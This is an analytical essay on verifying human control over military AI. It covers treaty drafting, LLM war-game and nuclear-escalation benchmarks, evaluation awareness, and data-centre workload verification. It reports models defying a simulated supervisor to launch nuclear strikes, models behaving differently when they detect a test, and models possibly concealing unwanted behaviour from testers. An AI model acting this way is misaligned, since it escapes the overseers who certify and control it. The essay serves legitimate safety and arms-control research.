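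Military practice has set a fairly low standard for human control. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, argues that armed forces' use of automated weapons since the 1960s has shaped what they regard as enough control. About 89 states operate air defence systems. Close-range ship defences, such as the American Phalanx, can track and target automatically, and an operator who has to authorise force often has only a couple of seconds to do so. Bode links the difficulty of supervising such systems to the shooting down of three airliners between 1988 and 2020. If these defences count as AI, Bessent's rule about "any military decisions" would prohibit equipment that navies have relied on for decades.

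### Sisson's and Jiang's red lines

Shortly before the September summit, Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, proposed a narrower rule in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), which also presents Jiang's ideas. Sisson argued that humans should keep sole authority to initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (the people, sensors and networks through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders). She would also protect strategically important infrastructure. Her reason is that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might have minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack.

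Jiang's red lines would forbid AI from deciding on its own whether to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Sisson's proposal sounds similar, but if a person starts an agent that then chooses its own targets, the state has arguably followed Sisson's rule and broken Jiang's. Under both rules, a state could still attack its rival's nuclear command if a person decided to do it.

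Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Sisson's is still the better basis for a clause because it names an actor, an action and a target. The Shenzhen understanding names only an actor and an action, and describes both vaguely.

### A first draft and six hard cases

A treaty lawyer might begin like this:

> Neither Party shall carry out an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other Party's nuclear command, control and communications networks unless a human being has initiated the attack.

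Suppose a commander signs a standing order in January that lets AI agents disable the rival's nuclear communications if sensors report incoming missiles. In August the software classifies sensor readings as incoming missiles and attacks. A person authorised the attack seven months earlier, but the software determined the timing, based on a warning that nobody checked. The negotiators could demand fresh approval for each attack, but a government that expects to lose contact with its commanders early in a war would resist, because it uses standing orders to prepare for that.

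An officer who presses a key four seconds after seeing a prompt has, on any ordinary reading, initiated the attack. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She pointed out that the person making the final decision often lacks the time or information to challenge the recommendation.

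**Automatic defensive replies.** If an intruder breaks into one country's missile-warning network, defensive software might trace the connection to a foreign server and disable it. That server might be part of a rival's nuclear communications, perhaps because the intruder had hijacked it to hide the intrusion's origin. The rival would see the reply as an attack, even though the defender considered it defensive. Jiang fears a similar sequence, in which the rival retaliates before it understands what happened. Requiring human approval for every defensive step would slow the defence to human speed, but exempting defensive actions would let a state label its attacks as defence.

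To gather intelligence from the messages on a network, an agent has to break in, gain an administrator's privileges and usually leave a program behind to keep the connection open. The same access would let it delete the messages, so technicians who find the program sitting idle can't tell whether its owner meant to spy or to attack. If a clause covered only attacks, the owner could easily claim the program was just for spying, but extending the clause to every intrusion would restrict espionage that both governments value.

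An officer might tell an AI agent that chooses its own steps to cut the power to a radar station. The agent might go through a communications hub and disable it on the way, although the hub also carries nuclear orders. The officer would have started the operation without deciding to attack nuclear communications, and might not have known what the hub was for. Such mistakes are quite plausible because the boundaries of nuclear command systems are unclear, in some countries more than others, according to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

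An AI agent can be updated after an officer has approved an operation that uses it. For example, an officer might approve an operation on Monday after reading the agent's test results. Engineers then install a new version of the model on Wednesday, and it carries out the operation on Friday. The officer's approval was based on tests of the old version, and even the engineers may not know how differently the new one behaves.

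### A redraft in checkable terms

Much of the trouble comes from "initiate" and "attack", which depend on what somebody decided or intended. A redraft could replace them with things that people can time, count or look up:

1. Each Party gives the other a list of its nuclear command networks.
2. No AI agent or other learned system of one Party may enter a listed network of the other, for any purpose, unless a named officer from an agreed roster has approved that operation.
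3. The officer must have the written plan for at least 15 minutes before approving it. An approval covers one operation and one version of the software, and lapses after 24 hours.
4. Before the operation starts, the officer's staff record the plan, the approval and the times in a sealed log.
5. Defensive software may act without approval only inside its owner's networks.

The owner of a log can keep it and still prove later that it has not been changed. At the end of each day, the owner's computer calculates a hash of that day's entry. The hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the entry. The owner sends only this string to the other side, which cannot work backwards from it to the text. If a dispute arises months later, the owner can reveal the entry and the other side can recalculate the string. A match proves that nobody has rewritten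 the entry since the string was sent. The owner would have to send a string every day, so that the other side could not infer an operation from the arrival of one. It would also have to add random text to each entry before calculating the hash, or the other side could test guesses such as "no operations today" against the string.

The redraft deals with each hard case on paper. The January order expires after a day, and Wednesday's new model needs a new approval. Espionage falls under the rule because the purpose of an entry no longer matters. If the hub is on the list, the agent that strays into it causes a breach whatever the officer intended. Similarly, a ship that passed too close broke the 1972 naval rules whatever its captain intended. The victim can see some of this itself, because its records show when an intruder entered and what commands the intruder sent.

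But each term is a proxy for human control, and a state could satisfy it without having any:

| Term | What it could establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Named officer | Who is responsible | An officer who approves everything, or a program that uses the officer's password |
| 15-minute minimum | The time between plan and approval | Whether the officer read the plan (40 plans opened together leave about 22 seconds each) |
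| Sealed log | That nobody changed an entry later | Operations that nobody recorded, and entries that were false from the start |
| Listed networks | Whether the rule covers the target | Secret networks, and civilian lines that carry nuclear orders |
| One software version | Which version the officer approved | Whether that version ran, and how it behaves in a situation nobody tested |

The list would probably be the hardest term to negotiate. The rival could use it to choose which networks to attack in a war, so each government would want to leave out its most sensitive ones. A government might also add ordinary military networks to protect them from spying. The 15-minute rule would be hardest to follow in a real emergency. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and leaders who believed one was coming would be reluctant to spend half that time waiting.

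A government that complied may also be unwilling to open its log to prove it. Suppose technicians find an agent in a listed network and suspect the rival. To show that it complied, the rival would have to reveal that one of its officers deliberately approved an intrusion into a nuclear command network. Most governments would find it safer to deny everything or blame a malfunction, even though an unapproved intrusion would be a breach and an approved one would not. An empty log would give the malfunction claim some support, but it would also be empty if the officer had told the staff to record nothing.

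A ban on all cyber operations against listed networks, whoever starts them, would avoid this. The victim would need to show only that an intrusion took place and where it came from. Tracing the source is hard, but the victim would no longer have to find out what happened in a foreign headquarters. However, both governments would have to stop spying on each other's nuclear command, and such spying can provide warning of an attack. Sisson's rule would let them continue, which probably makes it easier to accept but also makes it harder to check.

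### What an outsider could infer

Since neither country has offered the other any logs, each has to estimate the other's human control from indirect signs. The most informative sign is a very fast response. If a counterattack begins half a second after an intrusion, nobody had time to read a plan first, although somebody may have signed a standing order. A slow response is much weaker evidence of human review, because a program can be set to delay.

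Invented figures show how lopsided this evidence is. Suppose an analyst thinks a rival's cyber replies are equally likely to be automatic or to need approval. Suppose also that 80% of automatic replies, and 5% of approved ones, come within ten seconds. One fast reply raises the probability of automation from 50% to 94%, and one slow reply lowers it to 17%. If the rival programs its software to wait, so that 95% of its automatic replies are slow too, a slow reply leaves the probability at 50%. However, the rival would lose some of the advantage of automation by waiting, so it might not be willing to do so in a war.

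The number of staff limits how many decisions people can review, so it helps an outsider judge whether people could have reviewed the strikes in a bombing campaign as large as the one against Iran. It is much less useful for judging a strike on nuclear command, which might be a single operation that even one officer would have time to review.

Exercises may show what commanders plan to do when communications fail. If a force practises cutting off its headquarters and its attacks continue, a person or a system lower down has the authority to continue them. Intercepted radio traffic might show whether a junior officer is making the decisions. If officers accept every target the software proposes over several years of exercises, the software may be excellent or the officers may have stopped checking. To tell which, a foreign intelligence service would need to know whether the planners had inserted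 wrong targets to test the officers.

Manuals, contracts and advertisements can show what a weapon can do, but seldom how an operator used it. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that explodes on its target, to attack autonomously in March 2020. The manufacturer replied that an operator fully performs the drone's missions. Bode found that the company had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". The advertisement shows that the drone may have been able to attack by itself, but not which mode the operators chose. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) mentions a similar case, in which a Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly with no human involvement.

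The United States reveals more about its practice than China does. The Pentagon's inspector general found in May 2026 that the department had lost staff who worked on civilian harm and stopped funding a data platform on the subject, and that a senior committee had stopped meeting. Amnesty International's Amanda Klasing told the congressional commission that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the wrongful targeting of civilians. If she is right, American officials might be unable to answer China's questions about human control in a particular strike.

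Public evidence about China consists largely of official statements, which are poor evidence if the ambiguity is deliberate. The Party insists on its own control, so it may hesitate to hand grave decisions to software, but the army's wish to act faster than its opponents is a reason to do so. A stolen operating manual or an intercepted order could be stronger evidence than either argument. But a government that obtained one might not publish it, because doing so could reveal the source to Beijing. CNAS (2022) found high distrust on both sides in conversations with retired Chinese military leaders, so an accusation without the document would be easy to dismiss.

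## Experiments that test how language models decide about war

A government that refuses to open its logs to a rival could instead run many thousands of tests on the AI model its forces use, and certify that the model does not escalate a conflict unless someone with authority has told it to. Researchers have already run similar experiments. They asked language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to lead imaginary countries or to advise real ones in a crisis, and counted how often the models chose force. The answers varied with the wording and the deadline, and even from one run to the next. In one experiment, adding one sentence about a test cut the models' average willingness to start a war by almost two thirds.

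### What a certificate would have to cover

A model breaches the norm "do not escalate without authority" if it takes a step that makes a conflict worse without approval from anyone entitled to give it. Most of the experiments measure only whether models escalate. In them, the model plays either a national leader, who can launch missiles without anyone's permission, or an adviser, who doesn't act.

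A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues comes closer to testing the norm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the study's simulations with 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In some simulations, a model launched a nuclear strike in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Developers have since replaced those models, and a simulated supervisor is only a rough substitute for a chain of command. But a certificate would need tests of this kind, in which the model is given an order it can disobey.

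### War games between models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which a single language model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The team ran each of three scenarios ten times with each of five models from 2023. All five models built up their armed forces, none de-escalated significantly, and some runs turned sharply and unpredictably more aggressive within a day. GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons, but about 7% of actions were nuclear in the runs with GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

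In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear-armed powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

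In 95% of the games, at least one side passed the threshold that Payne labels tactical nuclear use. Some of the steps above that threshold are threats of larger strikes, so the figure may overstate how often a model used a nuclear weapon. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it passed the tactical threshold in only 17% of its games and lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it passed the threshold every time and won six games out of eight. A tester who had run only the open-ended games would have certified it as cautious. Payne concludes that safety tests need to vary the time pressure. However, each deadline came with its own scenario, so he cannot fully separate their effects, and four and eight games are very small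 samples.

A rival or tester who had watched Claude Sonnet 4 only in small crises would also have misjudged it in a large one. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but in the middle of the scale, where nuclear weapons became involved, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time.

Payne also built accidents into the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of going further than the model had chosen, and only the model that made the move learned that this was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice by accident, after choosing a less extreme action. Gemini reached it once, by choice. Payne could tell these cases apart because he had recorded each model's private choice, but the opponent saw only the strike, much as a warship's crew sees only an uncrewed vessel's course. In some games, a model described its own accident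 as an advantage in its written reasoning, because the other side might take it for boldness.

### The same question, asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) uses short questions instead of long games. It comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on military decision systems for the US government. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers then varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure. Eight American and Chinese models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

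In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers. They recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

When a model answered the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Only the order of the options changed between runs, and a separate check found that order had little effect on the escalation answers, so most of the variation probably comes from the models' built-in randomness, which the researchers had set fairly high. A military could lower it to get more consistent answers, but they would not necessarily be safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the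 most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

The country being advised affected the models' choices more than the sentences added to the prompt. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because some states do threaten early nuclear use and a good adviser might take that into account. Adding a sentence saying that the state's survival was at stake, followed by one that brought up a strategic nuclear strike, increased the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek's model and by about 4 for two others. The remaining five showed no significant change. All the prompts were in English, which may also have affected the answers. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models recommended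 a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and the benchmark, and it looks much more dangerous in the games. Part of the difference arises because each game gives a model several chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's deadline games lasted about 11 turns on average. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2% of its turns, independently of earlier turns, it would do so at least once in an 11-turn game about 20% of the time. If threats also counted and made up 10% of its choices, the figure would be 69%. The rest of the difference may come from the experience of losing turn after turn, which a single question can't reproduce. A certificate would therefore have to state whether its failure rate is per answer or per crisis.

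### What the games leave out

None of these experiments resembles a headquarters. The models worked from a few paragraphs of text, without live intelligence reports or staff officers who might object. They also had to choose from a fixed list of options, and the benchmark offered no way to ask for more information or consult an ally. When Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample with the option "None of the above", models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. On arms control they chose it 14 times out of 24, each time to propose conditional cooperation. Some of the models' apparent unwillingness to cooperate may therefore have come from the limited options.

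Jensen and colleagues also did not put their questions to officers or diplomats, partly because experts disagree so much that they would have needed a large group. Without a human comparison, nobody can say whether a model that threatens nuclear force in 15% of these scenarios is more dangerous than the people it would advise.

The games could overstate the danger as well as understate it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no consequences. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the consequences were real and did not mention a simulation, but their scenario, with eight countries named after colours, was not very convincing.

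### One added sentence

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), Maxim Chupilkin, a political scientist at Oxford, measured how much mentioning testing changes a model's answers about war. Chupilkin told each model that it was a country's leader, deciding whether to launch a full-scale war to make another government change its policy, then gave it five forecasts, each either low or high: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. The model replied with a number from 0 (definitely do not start the war) to 100 (definitely start it).

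Five forecasts with two possible values each give 2^5 = 32 scenarios. Twenty models from 13 developers, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged every scenario ten times under each of two conditions, for a total of 12,800 judgments. The only difference between the conditions was that in one of them the prompt began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." Alignment means that an AI system acts in accordance with human goals and values.

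The sentence lowered the average score from 20.72 to 7.29, a drop of 13.43 points (95% confidence interval 10.65 to 16.20). All 20 models became less willing to start the war. The drop was smallest for Gemini 3.5 Flash (5.41 points) and largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (26.77 points), whose average fell almost to zero.

The sentence also changed which factor influenced the models most. Without it, the probability of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models, and civilian victims had the most on the other three. With it, civilian victims had the most influence on 12 models and success on eight. Nine models switched from success to civilian victims, and none switched the other way.

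It would be easy to conclude that the models cared more about civilians when they were told of a test, but Chupilkin's figures mostly point to something else. Scores under the test sentence were bunched near zero, so every factor had less room to move them. He corrected for this by measuring each effect against the spread of the model's own scores in the same condition. The table shows how far a change from low to high moved the score, in standard deviations and ignoring direction:

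| Factor | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| Domestic support | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Civilian victims | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Military victims | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Economic cost | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The weight on civilian victims rose only slightly, within the margin of error. Civilian victims became the most influential factor mainly because the probability of success lost influence. Military victims and economic cost also lost influence, although both are reasons against war. A tester who looked only at the average score would have seen a more peaceful model and missed the change in how it weighed the facts.

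Chupilkin calls the effect evaluation reactivity, meaning that a model's behaviour changes when there are signs that it is being tested. He does not claim that any model was deceiving anyone. His experiment compares inputs with outputs, which can't reveal intentions. He also warns that the low scores do not show that the models are safe for military use.

He acknowledges other limits of the design. The cue was a single, unusually blunt sentence. "High" and "low" do not show how a model would respond to a forecast of 1,000 deaths or 100,000. He chose the 20 models for breadth rather than at random. He did not preregister the study, though he fixed the design before collecting the data.

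The bluntness of the cue matters most for verification, because the experiment can't separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values". The models may have taken "human values" as a hint about the answer somebody wanted, in which case the mention of a test was incidental. It would help to add one condition that asks the model to answer in line with human values without mentioning a test, and another that says the test concerns military judgement. If the first lowered scores as much as the original sentence and the second did not, the models would be following an instruction. That would be less worrying for ordinary tests, in which models are rarely told what the testers are looking for.

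Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which gave the steadiest answers on escalation in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, also changed the most when Chupilkin added his sentence. This complicates certification, because an inspector who got the same result from repeated tests would learn only that the model was consistent under test conditions, not whether it was consistent outside them.

### What a clean test record proves

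By the same arithmetic as for random inspections, 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This limit applies to real use only if the tests resemble real use and the model treats the two alike. If the model treats only one test in five as real, only those 600 tests show how it behaves in the field, and the limit rises to about 0.5%. If it treats none of them as real, the tests set no limit, just as visits to declared nuclear sites set no limit on undeclared ones.

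Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. Li and colleagues gave 12 models transcripts of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. The models' scores were equivalent to picking out the test from a random pair of one test and one real transcript 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each commercial family, the newest model did best. The study doesn't show that models make this distinction unprompted or act on it, and the transcripts were not military.

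Telling a model that it is in real use does not solve the problem. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still put the probability that they were being tested at 15% to 55%. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that a model may look safer partly because it recognises the test. Testers can't simply correct for this, because the size and even the direction of the effect differ between models, according to work summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). A model might also deliberately conceal unwanted behaviour from its testers, which would make a clean record even weaker evidence of safety.

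A tester learns more from failures than from passes. If a model escalates against orders in ten tests out of 3,000, its owner knows that it can do so and has ten transcripts to study, even if the rate in the field differs. But the owner also decides what to publish, and a government is unlikely to show its rival those transcripts.

### Which system did the testers test?

Suppose a ministry certifies a model in March. In April a contractor connects it to live intelligence reports, adds an instruction to protect the force whatever the consequences, and gives it a tool that can send orders to drones. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, have not changed. Even if inspectors could prove that the certified model was still running, its certification would be little evidence of how it behaves with these additions.

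The war experiments show how sensitive the results are to such changes. A deadline transformed GPT-5.2's behaviour, and a new country in the prompt tripled the rate of nuclear options in the benchmark. Changing a model's weights can matter even more. Rivera and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's safety training is fairly easy to undo by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of new examples. If fine-tuning took a model most of the way back to something like GPT-4-Base, the owner would have a far more violent model under the same name. The experiments did not vary tools or connected databases, so the size of their effects is unknown. Jensen and colleagues expect that tools and databases could change a model's behaviour, and recommend a rigorous evaluation of every fielded combination.

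If a system has five parts that its owner can change (instructions, documents, tools, settings and fine-tuning), and the armed forces use four versions of each, there are 4^5 = 1,024 possible systems. Testing each one 3,000 times would take about 3 million tests, which is only about eight times the number of responses that Jensen and colleagues collected. Good scenarios are therefore harder to get than computing power, because experts have to write and review them, and few would suit both a supply depot and a missile-warning centre.

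Outsiders can test the public versions of a rival's models. The benchmark's American researchers questioned four Chinese models, and Chupilkin reached all 20 of his through an ordinary commercial service. Companies can change the model behind such a service without notice, so he stored a timestamp and a model identifier with every answer. A military version may have different fine-tuning, instructions and tools, and foreign researchers can't reach it. Tests of the public versions can show how a family of models tends to behave, which may help an intelligence analyst but is not evidence of compliance.

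### Tests that do not announce themselves

The most developed way to reduce evaluation reactivity is to build tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Because the prompts came from real users, they contained few signs of a test. Compared with traditional tests, the rate at which the model showed awareness of an evaluation was much closer to the rate in real traffic.

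The team then compared its forecasts with what happened after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When a fault's rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. The forecast rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the observed ones, but one fault, "calculator hacking", was 21 times as common as predicted (35.2 cases per 100,000 against 1.7). For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming no change from the previous model.

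A military could use the same method on its own records for routine work such as summarising supply reports. But there are almost no earlier conversations about deciding to start a war to replay, and a rival would not have access to them. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chatbot conversations also give informative, though weaker, forecasts. This helps outside auditors of ordinary chatbots, but not those of targeting software.

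For the gravest decisions, the task itself may reveal that it is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that developers probably don't yet use models for many high-stakes tasks, so a model given one has good reason to suspect a test. The test is still a reasonable guide if the same task would raise the same suspicion in real use. In a war, though, that suspicion would be worrying, because a model might handle a real nuclear alert as if it were an exercise.

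Developers can partly check whether a model recognises their tests by counting how often it mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam did this in safety evaluations and in ordinary use. The rates were similar except in the evaluation of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. The developers add that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so silence does not prove that the model was unaware.

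### Testing the whole system, and testing it again

A military could also use an exercise to test the complete system, with its real instructions, databases, tools and operators. Staff would feed a false crisis into the software they normally use, without telling most of the operators, and record whether any order went out without approval. This would test the norm on authority directly, which neither the games nor the benchmark did. It would also catch human failures, such as an officer who approves everything. But operators who realise it is an exercise may behave better too, and commanders would hesitate to connect software under test to real weapons. Disconnecting the weapons would change the system again.

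A foreign observer would learn more from such an exercise than from any published score, but the host could install different software the next day. In principle, retesting after each change would address that problem. Rerunning a fixed set of questions takes little effort once they are written, and a military could do it automatically after every update. There is little published evidence on how well this works for decisions about war. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the specific versions they tested, and Payne expected newer models to replace his soon. Neither repeated the tests before and after a known update, which would show how far one version's results apply to the next.

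The rule would also have to define what counts as a change. New weights obviously count. But a system connected to an intelligence database receives new data every few minutes, and any of it could alter an answer. A workable rule might require a full retest for new weights, tools or instructions, and only random spot checks for new data.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes internally rather than its answers. One common tool is a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier trained on those numbers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models studied, though far from perfectly. A tester could use such a probe to discard, or at least count, the tests that a model has recognised as tests.

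A more ambitious method is steering, in which researchers change the model's internal numbers to make it behave as if it were in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to add certain notes to its computer code only during evaluations. When they steered it towards deployment, it added fewer notes. This is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for, an advantage that inspectors looking for an unknown tendency to escalate would not have.

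Fujimoto and Benz compare these methods with a detector used in nuclear arms control, which measured neutrons from warheads. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty used it to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and experts on both sides could check the reading against an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz judge that no method for examining a model's internals yet produces evidence that AI experts would generally accept as conclusive. These methods also require the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for the leading commercial models. A government would be even less willing to hand over the weights of a military model, since a rival could run a copy and search for situations in which it fails.

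## Proposals to verify AI workloads in data centres

Inspectors could use the neutron detector to distinguish the SS-20 from the SS-25 because warheads emit neutrons and the two missiles carried different arrangements of them. Taking the reading caused little disruption to the base, and the Soviet Union could not have changed it without changing the warheads. An AI model emits no such signal. If engineers retrain it to pick targets more freely, the new weights file can be exactly the same size, run on the same chips and use about the same amount of power. Fujimoto and Benz argue that there is therefore no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from an AI system before it happens.

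The proposals would verify the computing done in data centres instead of tracking the model files themselves. Operators would declare which models their data centres run and what workloads (computing jobs) they carry out. Inspectors would compare these declarations with evidence from cables, power meters and rerunning calculations. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised AI chips, and so does serving it to millions of users. These chips are expensive and much easier to count than copies of a file.

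### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, set out a detailed plan for rules on both training and deployment. They limit it to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Inspectors would have to establish that

- the declared work took place as described,
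- it followed the rules,
- the declared data centres did no other large jobs, and
- no large data centres were hidden.

A state that wanted to cheat would choose whichever of these was easiest to get around, so the whole arrangement is only about as strong as its weakest part. The plan therefore has six layers, each a largely separate source of evidence that could in principle cover all four points:

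| Layer | What it observes | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code, models and data on each chip | Chips whose design and manufacture both sides trust | On sale, but probably too weak against a determined state |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Devices on the cables, and unencrypted traffic or the keys to it | In development; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
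| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar signs of how much work the chips do | Sensors in the data centre, and a separate facility for rerunning work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Regular, protected contact with staff | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between employees' accounts | Permission to question staff | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
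| National intelligence | Whatever spies, intercepts and cyber operations find | No permission from the other side | In use already, but hard for third parties to verify |

Security features built into chips offer the most detailed view of AI workloads. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, which could sign a record of every job. Confidential Computing, a related feature, lets two parties feed encrypted data to one agreed program without revealing it to each other. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this by running confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined. But researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of such features in 2024, according to Intel. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

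Commercial products in 2026 don't yet solve the problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes chip-based proofs as better suited to tasks on a single chip than to whole clusters. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), NVIDIA documents support for these proofs on its H100 and B200 chips, but none of the four model vendors in the study offers them through its customer interface.

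A power meter is simpler but reveals much less. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) considers an inspector who sees only the total power, while the operator controls the workload, number formats and clock speeds, all of which affect how much computing the chips do for a given amount of electricity. The meter also can't confirm that the declared work ran. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries a finer measurement, recording the current flowing into an NVIDIA H200 chip, including during training hidden within declared everyday use.

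The verification layers that depend on people need the least preparation. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 712 for Gemini. Developing a forbidden model on that scale would therefore require many people to keep it secret. A military unit that only runs a finished model needs far fewer people, who would probably be better at keeping secrets.

### From a sealed record to a rerun

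Suppose that two states agree that a certain data centre will run only one approved model. A check on its work could go like this:

1. The operator calculates a hash of the model's weights and gives it to the inspectors. This is the same kind of short string that could seal a log of human approvals, and it would change if anyone altered a single weight.
2. Devices on the data centre's cables calculate a hash of all the traffic and send it to the inspectors, who note the time. The operator keeps the full requests and answers.
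3. Some weeks later the inspectors pick hashes at random. The operator has to produce the matching requests and answers, along with the settings the model used.
4. Computers in a facility that both sides trust confirm that the text matches the hashes, then run the approved model on the same requests.
5. The computers compare the new answers with the recorded ones and tell the inspectors only whether they match.

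*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device to carry out the second step. According to the paper, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, however busy the data centre is. The paper's estimate is that a demonstration model would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

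Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave. The verification device also evens out the timing of messages and rewrites their spare fields, because an operator could otherwise use either to send out undeclared results. The two sides generate the random numbers for the rewriting together, in a digital version of a coin toss, so that neither can choose them.

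The device monitors the cables between the data centre and the outside world. It makes it hard to get the results of a secret job out, though it doesn't stop the job from running. This works well for a commercial service whose customers are elsewhere, but in a military headquarters the officers who use the results may sit in the same building. The device would then have to monitor the cables between the computers and the officers' screens, and guards would have to make sure nobody carried results out by hand.

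### Why honest reruns differ

Two runs of the same model on the same request can give different answers, even if the operator is honest, because computers round their numbers. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 plus 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it first adds the two small numbers, it gets 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip performs billions of such additions, and their order can depend on how many other requests it is processing at the same time.

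The differences are tiny, but occasionally one changes a word, which can change the text that follows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model, with its deliberate randomness switched off, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs. An inspector who demanded identical text would accuse many honest operators.

Their method compares the answers one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model gives every candidate token i a score ℓᵢ. It then adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T, and picks the candidate with the highest total:

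zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ.

Anyone who knows the seed, the starting value of the random-number generator, can reproduce the noise exactly. The inspectors' computer reads the recorded text up to a given point and calculates which token the approved model should have picked next. The divergence is the total for that token minus the total for the recorded token, and it is zero if the two tokens match.

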